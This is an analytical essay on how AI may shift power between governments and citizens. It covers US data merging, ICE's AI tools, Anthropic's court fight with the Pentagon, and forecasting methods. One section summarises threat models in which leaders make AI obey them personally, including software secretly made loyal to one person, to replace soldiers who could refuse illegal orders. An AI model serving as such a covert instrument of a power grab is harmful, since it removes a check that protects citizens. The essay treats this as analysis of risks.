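The United States is the hardest case for a forecast based on past scores, because its V-Dem rating dropped sharply in a single year. In the earlier invented example of an interaction effect, the technology changes the ruler's entrenchment by 10 − 15 × constraints. If V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index stands in for constraints, the technology reduces entrenchment by 1.25 at the 2024 score of 0.75 and increases it by 1.45 at the 2025 score of 0.57. A forecaster using the latest score in early 2025, the one for 2024, would have predicted the wrong direction. The 2025 score came out in 2026, when the government had already spent about a year combining its databases.

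American agencies have traditionally kept their records separate, and since 1974 a privacy law has limited how they share them. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data so they could find waste and fraud. The government also wanted the records for immigration enforcement, and opponents sued over several of the transfers.

| Records | Who sought them | Main rulings |
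|---|---|---|
| Social Security | DOGE, a team Trump created to cut spending | A trial judge blocked access in March 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the block in June. |
| Income tax | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | A trial judge blocked the sharing in November 2025. In a separate case, an appeals panel declined to block the agreement in February 2026. |
| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | The Department of Homeland Security | A trial judge blocked the sharing for 20 states in August 2025. In December he allowed contact details and immigration status but not medical records. |

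Matching records has legitimate uses. Bihar's payment reform cut theft by linking payments to named workers, and Congress has authorised some sharing for law enforcement. But a merged database makes it easier to find everything the state knows about a critic.

Court orders limited some of the sharing, but they often came after the data had moved. By the time of the November ruling, the tax office had already given ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people. Judges also depend on the government to report accurately what it has done. In January 2026, seven months after the Supreme Court restored DOGE's access to Social Security data, the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements in that case. It disclosed that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and that one of them had signed an agreement with a group that wanted to overturn election results.

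### AI in immigration enforcement

ICE uses AI as well as merged records. In April 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir, an American data analysis company, $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track their cases. Agents photograph people in the street with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which compares their faces with government photographs. Officials told reporters in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas.

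The major early ruling in this area concerned the policy rather than the software. In September 2025, a federal judge in Boston found that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. Such a ruling can protect people whom the government singles out for their opinions, but it does less for someone whom an app misidentifies, because she has to learn about the match before she can challenge it. Illinois and Chicago challenged the use of Mobile Fortify in January 2026 as part of a wider lawsuit over immigration raids.

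Federal agents can also benefit from systems they don't own. Flock Safety, a private company, sells number-plate cameras to thousands of local police forces, and some local officers have searched the shared network on behalf of immigration agents. Sania and colleagues, who chose Flock as their American case, argue that such fragmented systems can escape oversight because responsibility is spread among so many bodies. A court order against one police department leaves the rest of the network running. This is a drawback of dividing power between many governments, which usually counts as a constraint.

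### A supplier's limits on surveillance

A company that supplies AI can also refuse to let the government use it for certain purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

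An "all lawful uses" clause protects citizens only as well as the law does. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Staff could not read millions of such records, but a language model could help turn them into a file on each person.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that the military cannot do without it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. *AI's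 Political Impact* lists supply chain risk designations among the powers that governments hold over AI firms.

Hegseth issued formal designations under two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruling** | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 to 1 |
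| **Definition of a supply chain risk** | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product so that it fails to function |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The government mainly argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military operates. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that one of the company's executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He said this raised concern that the company might disable its software.

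The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but considered them irrelevant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges in the majority had also stressed how unpredictable AI is at the hearing in May.

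The majority's free speech reasoning relied on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The California court found this undisputed, along with the fact that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the unpredictability that troubled the judges in Washington is no reason to exclude Anthropic in particular. The fear that Anthropic might train a later version to refuse certain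 tasks is specific to the company and more reasonable, but the Pentagon's tests could probably detect many such refusals.

The government also did not act as if Anthropic were a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Federal agencies later worked with the company on its Mythos model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but it objected to the much broader punishment, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

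The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the 2018 law at issue in Washington defines a risk more broadly than the 2010 law at issue in California. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, so for now the government has kept the power that matters most to it. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, a supplier's contract will do little to limit surveillance, especially since Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

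On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

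The dispute also shows how much the speed of correction depends on who is harmed. Anthropic sued in both courts within ten days of Hegseth's announcement and won in California less than six months later. Its supporters in the Washington case included 149 former judges, retired military leaders and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Australia's courts were independent throughout Robodebt, but most of the people it harmed could not afford a lawyer, and the typical debt was too small to justify hiring one.

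## How AI could weaken the institutions themselves

Courts stopped several automated abuses in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and the judges, lawyers and reporters involved worked much as they had before AI. A forecast based on today's institutions assumes that such people will keep their influence. In the earlier hypothetical example, the technology begins to favour the ruler once constraints fall below two-thirds. A country that starts at 0.8 reaches that point in a little under seven years if it loses 0.02 a year, but in sixteen months if it loses 0.1 a year, before an annual index has recorded much of the change.

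Several writers argue that AI itself could cause such losses. Most are writing about AI that is more capable, or much more widely used, than what governments have today, so they rely more on reasoning than on data.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

To close a legislature, a ruler needs soldiers to surround it and police to arrest its members, and either group may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. They assume that AI will become able to do much of the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, and that leaders will be able to make it obey them personally, even when their orders break the law. A leader could then use AI to replace people who might refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues also warn that someone could secretly make software that others install loyal to himself, or that a few people could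 keep the most capable AI for their own use. The danger can therefore come from an elected president or a company executive as well as from a general.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related limit on rulers. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. An automated force has no family ties to those groups, so replacing soldiers with one would weaken this limit.

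Replacing only some of the people might be enough. Suppose a president needs ten of twelve military units to carry out an illegal order, and each commander has a 60 per cent chance of obeying. The table shows what happens if machines that always obey replace some of the units.

| Units replaced | Human units that must still obey | Chance that enough obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 12 | 8% |
| 4 | 6 of 8 | 32% |
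| 8 | 2 of 4 | 82% |

In these figures, each commander decides independently. Real commanders watch each other, and one who expects the others to refuse is more likely to refuse too, so the change could be more sudden than the table shows.

Soldiers and police who are reluctant to follow orders can help protect a democracy, as South Korea recently showed. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough members got inside to vote the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It found that the Assembly had been able to vote partly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index scores courts and legislatures, but it does not measure whether troops would hesitate. A government could therefore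 remove this protection by automating its security forces without lowering its score.

So far, governments have replaced such people only on a small scale. Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and Bihar's payment system bypassed district officials who had ignored an instruction. Neither case involved an illegal order.

A ruler who relies on machines also has to trust whoever built and maintains them, which may be harder than trusting a general he has known for twenty years. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But those refusals would stop a government only until it found a more compliant supplier. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude a company that would not accept its terms.

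### The intelligence curse

Governments have an interest in healthy, educated citizens partly because they tax what those citizens earn. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could end this interest, much as oil has in some countries. Political scientists call a state that lives on income from a resource, instead of on taxing its people's work, a rentier state. The argument has four steps:

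1. AI becomes able to do most jobs more cheaply than people can.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, computing power, land and energy.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from these owners and less from wages.
4. Spending on schools, health and fair courts no longer pays for itself, and citizens who contribute little money have little power to demand it.

In an example with invented figures, a school costs 5 and raises its pupils' later wages by 30. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the government gets back 7.5, so a selfish dictator and an elected government would both build it. Once AI does most of the work, the school raises wages by only 10 and the government gets back 2.5, so the dictator would not build it. An elected government that values the parents' votes at 4 would still build it, because it gains 6.5 in total. If this reasoning is right, differences in institutions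 would matter more after AI than before, as long as the elections remain real.

Norway is the usual counterexample to Drago and Laine's argument. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people have benefited. But Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This fits the earlier finding that resource wealth did less harm to growth where institutions were stronger. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but object that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

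Drago and Laine propose that the curse is taking hold when government accounts look more like those of Norway (about 30 per cent from oil), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent from oil). For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway and the Congo get almost the same share of revenue from natural resources, yet Norway has some of the world's best public services and the Congo is one of the world's five poorest countries. The share can show that a government depends less on its people for money, but not how it will treat them.

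Autocracies also differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil spend on the population when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that threat by helping rulers find plotters early and by supplying cheap armed drones. If so, future rulers in Oman's position would have less reason to spend on the population. Xu's finding that Chinese counties with working surveillance spent less on welfare is modest evidence for this part of the argument.

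AI income would also differ from oil income in ways that matter for a forecast. Oil states can usually tax their own oil, but most countries have no large AI company to tax. If foreign software replaced their clerks and accountants, they could lose wage taxes and gain little in return, which would leave them poor rather than rich enough to do without their citizens. Oil states also sell to foreigners who have incomes of their own, whereas an economy that stopped paying people would lose most of its customers. Drago and Laine answer that production could serve what companies, governments and the very rich want, such as data centres, weapons or space travel. That is possible, but such an economy would be very unlike the present one. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of national income there had stayed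 close to 60 per cent for more than a century.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning beyond taxes. People influence governments, markets and culture by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems have always needed human work. "Gradual disempowerment" is the loss of both kinds of influence as AI takes over that work, without a coup or an AI rebellion. In a milder version, people live comfortably and still vote, but politicians depend on AI to explain existing law, recommend changes and draft them. In the extreme version, people cannot afford basic necessities and the state treats them as a nuisance.

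Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution rescues a failing one, the rescue can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI firms. The payments solve the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. A government that wants to punish a region or a group can then stop its payments, much as India's federal government froze Bihar's payments over missing paperwork.

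This answer depends on who controls the payments. A constitutional right to the income, enforced by independent courts, would make it much harder for a government to use the payments against its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI puts pressure on the courts too. Their argument then becomes difficult to test, because they could say of any safeguard that AI may weaken it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes things to measure, including AI's share of national income, the complexity of legislation, and how far police and courts rely on AI. None of these alone would settle whether AI is weakening institutions, because other causes can move them too. Laws, for example, were getting longer well before AI could write them.

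The forecast also assumes that technical progress continues without serious interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for this assumption. Mass unemployment or lost elections could lead governments to restrict AI before it had replaced most workers, and the process would then partly stop itself. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, treats a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. This seems to fit the evidence better than Drago and Laine's view that the curse happens by default.

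### Delegated decisions

The institutions that restrain a government could also lose the skills they need. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems "erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making, and isolate people from each other". Courts, universities and the press adapt because people inside them question each other, learn from the answers and take responsibility for their decisions. When a system supplies a finished answer, people no longer have occasion to do this. Hartzog and Silbey call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they mean that most of the harm comes from AI working as intended, so better software or a more honest government would not prevent it.

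AI could weaken a national audit office by replacing the junior staff who would have become its senior auditors. Junior auditors learn by reading contracts and having a senior colleague correct them. If software reads the contracts, the office can save money by hiring fewer juniors. Drago and Laine predict that AI will replace companies' entry-level staff first and then more senior staff. If an office with 100 senior auditors loses 8 per cent of them each year and doesn't replace them, it will have 66 after five years and 43 after ten. Its reports will look as good as before until the software makes a mistake that only an experienced auditor would notice.

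In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by George and Klaus, 64 per cent of American federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local ones reported using AI at least several times a week. These figures show how many officials are exposed to the risk of losing skills, but not whether any have lost them. The best evidence of harm so far comes from Sania and colleagues, who found human review that was only a formality, but officials approved bad decisions without reading them long before AI.

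The claim is also broader than the argument for it. Marcus praises the work highly in *How Generative AI is destroying society* but would limit the claim to generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Some older automation is worse than what might replace it. The American tax service has audited poor families at a high rate when they claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to process. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) suggest in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that more capable AI could consider a family's circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

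Courts, auditors and legislatures can adopt AI too, as Brazil's audit court has. California's state government has used AI to help make sense of residents' comments in Engaged California, a public consultation. Such tools strengthen a constraint on power if staff can still tell when the output is wrong. In a 2025 survey of Californians reported by George and Klaus, only 4 per cent said that AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37 per cent did not know.

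Researchers could test Hartzog and Silbey's view by following tribunals that adopted AI at different times. They could plant errors in some drafts and measure what share the judges caught each year. If that share fell only among judges who used AI, that would be serious evidence of lost expertise.

### The narrow corridor

AI could also leave institutions intact but too weak to restrain the state. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty needs a strong state and a strong society at once. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that dominates its people, while a state much weaker than society is an "absent Leviathan" that can't enforce the law or protect the weak. Free countries stay in the corridor between the two because state and society keep growing stronger in response to each other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after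 the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the process with Britain in the 1830s. Rural workers rioted against farm machinery and low wages, and the state suppressed them by force. In 1833 the Factory Act sent inspectors into factories to limit child labour, which extended the state's reach and gave workers some of the protection they wanted. The project uses language models to score countries on both kinds of power. But its British material includes a note that Acemoglu and Robinson place the country inside the corridor in this period, so the scores are hardly an independent check on their theory.

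Bullock and colleagues apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They expect AGI to make laws easier to enforce and society more "legible" to the state, a term from the anthropologist James C. Scott for how easily officials can see and record what people do. In an early example from 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and the police mostly ignore it. A government that could detect every small offence could lawfully prosecute whichever critics it chose.

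Bullock and colleagues think AI could also push a country out of the other side of the corridor, by helping people hide money, invent identities or organise on a scale the state cannot follow. They do not say which direction is more likely. A country with a weak government and active armed groups might face this danger long before it faced an overly powerful state.

Unlike an index score, the corridor accounts for how fast state and society are changing as well as where they start, and a country's safety depends on both. Suppose state and society both start at 5 out of 10, and the country stays free while the gap between them is no more than 2. AI will eventually add 4 to each, but the state gets its gain over two years and society over eight. After two years the state is at 9 and society at 6, which is outside the corridor. If neither side interfered with the other, the gap would close by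 the eighth year. But the government can use its lead in the meantime to shut newspapers and ban civic groups, and society may never catch up.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the main reason to doubt such rapid change. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Governments provide good examples of slow change. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a fraud-detection program to identify fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no procedure for doing so.

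Slow adoption protects a country only if the state moves no faster than those who restrain it. A police force can buy a finished system in months, while a legislature may need years to pass a law about it. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. Matching a face to a photograph is easy to check, while deciding whether a surveillance programme is proportionate, as a judge must, is open-ended. If that gap persists, AI will help the police sooner than it helps the courts. Kapoor and colleagues urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so they do not expect slow change to be enough.

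### The J-curve

All these arguments imply that open societies have something to lose. Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk firm Eurasia Group, goes further, arguing in the Nepali Times that openness itself may become a weakness. Two decades ago he plotted countries' stability against their openness as a "J-curve". On this curve, very closed countries are fairly stable, half-open ones are likely to become unstable under stress, and very open ones are the most stable.

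Bremmer now expects AI to change this J-curve in two stages. First, as AI spreads, both the most closed and the most open countries become less stable, and the J flattens into a shallow U. Later, a few governments and companies gain control of the best models, and the closed countries become the most stable. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented to illustrate his argument. A score of 10 is the most stable.

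| | Closed | Half-open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| **As AI spreads** | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| **Once a few control the best AI** | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Given these numbers, a researcher who measured AI's effect during the first stage would conclude that AI weakens closed states, and a forecast based on that result would be wrong about the second stage.

To support the argument, Bremmer notes that the internet helped protesters in the Arab Spring and that governments later used data and surveillance to regain control. This makes a reversal plausible, but many other things happened in those years that could also explain the governments' recovery. The 2024 elections were an early test for open societies, and George and Klaus report that AI harmed the elections less than many people had feared. In Romania, a partial exception, a court annulled the first round of the presidential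 election after reports that a Russian operation had used AI and other digital tools to influence it.

The second stage also depends on a few actors controlling the best models. Bremmer accepts that freely available models could prevent this, citing activists in Taiwan who are adapting one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The best of these are currently only months behind the best commercial models, so control has not consolidated as he fears. Stability is also different from entrenchment, since a democracy can be very stable while replacing its government every four years, and a dictatorship can be unstable because of repeated coups.

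### What could happen first

The arguments differ in how much of what they describe has already happened and in how much warning a forecaster would get. The last column is a rough judgement.

| How institutions weaken | Observed by late 2026 | Still projected | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI replaces people who can refuse orders** | Fewer new police officers in parts of China | Security forces that can act with few people | Years while forces automate, then perhaps hours |
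| **Governments live on AI revenue** | Small corporate share of taxes in most rich countries | Governments that need few workers | Years, visible in public accounts |
| **Delegation wears down expertise** | Wide use of AI by officials, some empty human reviews | Courts and auditors that cannot judge their own tools | Years, but hard to see |
| **State capacity outgrows constraints** | Cheaper surveillance and merged records | A lasting escape from control | Months to a few years |

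Of the four mechanisms, state capacity outgrowing its constraints would make a forecast fail soonest, because governments can already buy the AI it requires. It is also the only one that could plausibly matter within a single term of office. The United States merged federal databases while its constraints were weakening, mostly for reasons other than AI. Ordinary politics can weaken a legislature while software strengthens the executive, and the combined effect is larger than a forecaster would predict from either alone. Elections deteriorated more in countries that bought more surveillance AI during unrest, so weak democracies may face the same combination, whether or not the AI caused the deterioration.

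Automated security forces would probably come later but could do more damage at once. A president who wants to defy a vote in the legislature has usually had to persuade thousands of armed people to ignore it, and automation could reduce the number he needs. Outsiders could estimate that number from military budgets and police staffing, but no index of institutions currently includes it.

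## Forecasting the effect of AI in a particular country

Ministers, aid agencies and civic groups usually need to know what will probably happen if a particular government buys a particular system, rather than how AI affects power in general. The evidence supports only rough forecasts, but an analyst can make them in steps that other people can check and dispute.

### From a purchase to a probability

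1. Name the system and the office that controls it. "AI in policing" is too vague to forecast, but "face matching that the capital's police can run without a warrant" is specific enough.
2. Find out why the government wants the system and what was happening when it signed the contract.
3. Score constraints on the executive and state capacity separately, and note whether each is rising or falling.
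4. Choose the closest case that researchers have measured. A match in the system's use and controller matters more than a match in region or brand.
5. Adjust for the main differences between that case and this one.
6. State a probability and a deadline, and say what evidence would show that the forecast was wrong.

The timing of a surveillance AI purchase is more informative than the supplier's nationality. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but researchers disagree about whether China's sales favour such governments. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan (2022) used three datasets and found that more countries bought surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, and that regime type explained American AI exports but not Chinese ones. Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with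 other advanced exports and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A Chinese contract should therefore change a forecast only slightly.

A good score for the courts can mislead if no ruler has tested them. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (Van Lit, 2026) compares an untested democracy to a driver who wears no seatbelt but has never crashed. The study took 50 episodes in which elected leaders weakened democracy, matched them with similar countries where this did not happen, and made 21 comparisons that each isolated one factor. No single formal institution clearly prevented the decline from starting, but lower ideological polarisation did. By contrast, *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova, 2026) found that civil society, the rule of law and well-established parties were the strongest direct predictors of democracy in 113 countries.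 These results are compatible if institutions protect a democracy only in combination. An analyst should look for several working constraints rather than rely on one respected court, and should also record polarisation.

Adjustments are easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose police misused the system in 20 per cent of comparable cases, which is odds of 0.25. The analyst learns that the police ordered this system two weeks after a march. She judges that such timing is three times as common among governments that later misuse a system as among those that don't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43 per cent. The factor of three is a guess, but writing it down lets others challenge it.

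One outcome can't refute a forecast of 70 per cent, so analysts have to make many forecasts and score them all. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, so an analyst whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than that.

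### Six regime changes

The base rate is often the weakest part of a forecast. Beraja and colleagues provide one of the few for surveillance AI. They divided 44 autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they had imported during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 countries with above-median imports became a consolidated democracy (5 per cent), compared with five of the 23 countries that imported less (22 per cent).

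The gap is wide, but it comes from only six countries. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives the chance of a gap this large if imports made no difference. (The calculation that follows is not by Beraja and colleagues and uses only their counts.)

Suppose that the same six countries would have become democracies whatever they had bought. There are 7,059,052 ways to choose six countries from 44, and 21 × 33,649 = 706,629 of them include exactly one of the 21 heavy importers and five of the other 23 countries. Chance alone would produce the observed split 10.0 per cent of the time. The table covers every possible split.

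| Heavy importers among the six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability by chance** | 1.4% | 10.0% | 26.3% | 33.4% | 21.5% | 6.6% | 0.8% |

A two-sided test adds the probability of the observed split to the probabilities of all other splits, in either direction, that are no more likely. The total is 1.4 + 10.0 + 6.6 + 0.8 = 18.8 per cent, or a p-value of about 0.19. Even if imports had no effect, nearly one sample in five would look at least this uneven, and researchers usually want fewer than one in twenty. If one more heavy importer had become a democracy, the p-value would have been 0.42.

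This does not show that the imports were harmless. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from almost zero to 24 per cent for heavy importers and from 7 to 44 per cent for the rest, so the data are consistent with a large effect or with none. A researcher would need roughly 60 countries in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size. Even a sample that large would not solve the problem of selection.

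### How well models predict democratic decline

Base rates for democratic decline come from many more countries, but they depend on the question. In a 2025 policy brief, V-Dem reported that 54 per cent of democracies had not backslid since 1994. Where decline began, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes whose outcome was known, or 84 per cent. Another 15 episodes were unfinished, so the final share will be between 64 per cent (41 of 64) and 88 per cent (56 of 64). Yet over any two years, about 4 per cent of all countries fall to a lower regime category. An analyst could therefore start from 4 or 84 per cent for the same country, depending on the deadline and whether she thinks a decline has begun.

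Statistical models can narrow this down. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimated the risk that each of 169 countries would drop at least one step in 2022 or 2023 on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. It averaged three machine learning models with access to over 400 variables. V-Dem also ran test forecasts for 2010 to 2019 and reported two scores:

- The AUC-ROC score was 0.85. Given one country that was about to drop and one that was not, the model assigned the higher risk to the right one 85 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.
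- The AUC-PR score was 0.45. Averaged over shorter and longer lists of high-risk countries, a little under half of the countries on the list did drop. Guessing would score about 0.04.

The forecasts are a good guide to where to look, but they raise many false alarms. They also don't measure AI's effect. Besides its own indicators, V-Dem uses data on population, economic output, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict, and it names no source on governments' use of AI. The coup forecasts for 2020 in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* are slightly more relevant, since they use mobile phones per person and the share of people online. AI might still affect these forecasts indirectly, for instance if it lowers a country's score for civil liberties, but the forecasts wouldn't show how much of the risk came from AI.

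A model can also lose its accuracy. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues) reported forecasting instability two years ahead with over 80 per cent accuracy, using only a few variables and data from 1955 to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that this model performed best between 1995 and 2004, the period the original team used to test it, and relatively poorly in later years. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Widespread AI could well change them again.

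News reports can help show which way a country is changing before annual indices record it. *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text* (Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues, 2026) compares headlines from more than 170 countries with sample headlines about coups, evasions of term limits and attacks on the judiciary. It uses the matches to identify such events and forecast new ones up to 12 months ahead. The forecasts separate riskier from safer periods "relatively well", according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*. They would probably work less well where the government controls the newspapers.

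### Three invented countries

The probabilities in this table are judgements, not results from a model. Each range covers the figures that a careful analyst could defend.

| Country and purchase | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable autocracy**, facial recognition after protests | Police use it to identify protesters within three years | 80–95% |
| | It noticeably reduces protest within three years | 45–70% |
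| **Weak democracy**, digital procurement | Prices fall for comparable goods within three years | 35–60% |
| | The government uses the records selectively against opponents within three years | 15–35% |
| **Mature democracy in decline**, merged citizen databases | A court restricts at least one data transfer within two years | 75–90% |
| | Officials use merged records against a critic within two years | 30–55% |

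The autocracy scores 1 out of 10 for constraints and 8 for capacity, and neither is changing. Its interior ministry signed the contract two months after large protests, and the police will run the system. They have a motive and the staff to use it, and nobody can stop them, so the first probability is high. China is the closest measured case for the effect on protest, and police facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest there. The range is lower here because the Chinese estimate was imprecise and this country lacks China's network of informants. The forecast would look wrong if, after three years, cities that received the system early had as many protests as cities still waiting for it.

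Predicting whether the ruler survives is easier but less informative. He might have an 85 per cent chance of lasting five years without the cameras and an 85 to 90 per cent chance with them, so an analyst who sees him last will learn almost nothing about their effect.

The weak democracy scores 5 for constraints and 3 for capacity, and both scores are also steady. After a scandal over hospital contracts, its finance ministry will publish every tender and use software to flag suspicious ones. Ukraine's system is the closest in design, but the best measurements come from Indian payment reforms. Those reforms reduced theft from wages and pensions, not the prices in government contracts, and officials who lost money from one reform got it cancelled. Both facts lower the estimated chance that prices will fall. If the ministry kept the data to itself, that chance would drop to perhaps 20–40 per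 cent, and the chance of selective use would rise to 30–55 per cent. An independent comparison of what public and private buyers pay for fuel or paper could prove the price forecast wrong.

The third country's score for constraints has fallen from 8 to 6 in two years, while its score for capacity has stayed at 8. The president has ordered agencies to merge tax, health and immigration records, with the stated aim of finding fraud. The closest case is the United States, where judges limited some transfers, though often too late. Because that case is still unfolding, the analyst gives a wide range for the chance that the government will use the merged records against critics. If the country's courts have issued no restriction after two years, she will have overrated them and should lower her score for constraints.

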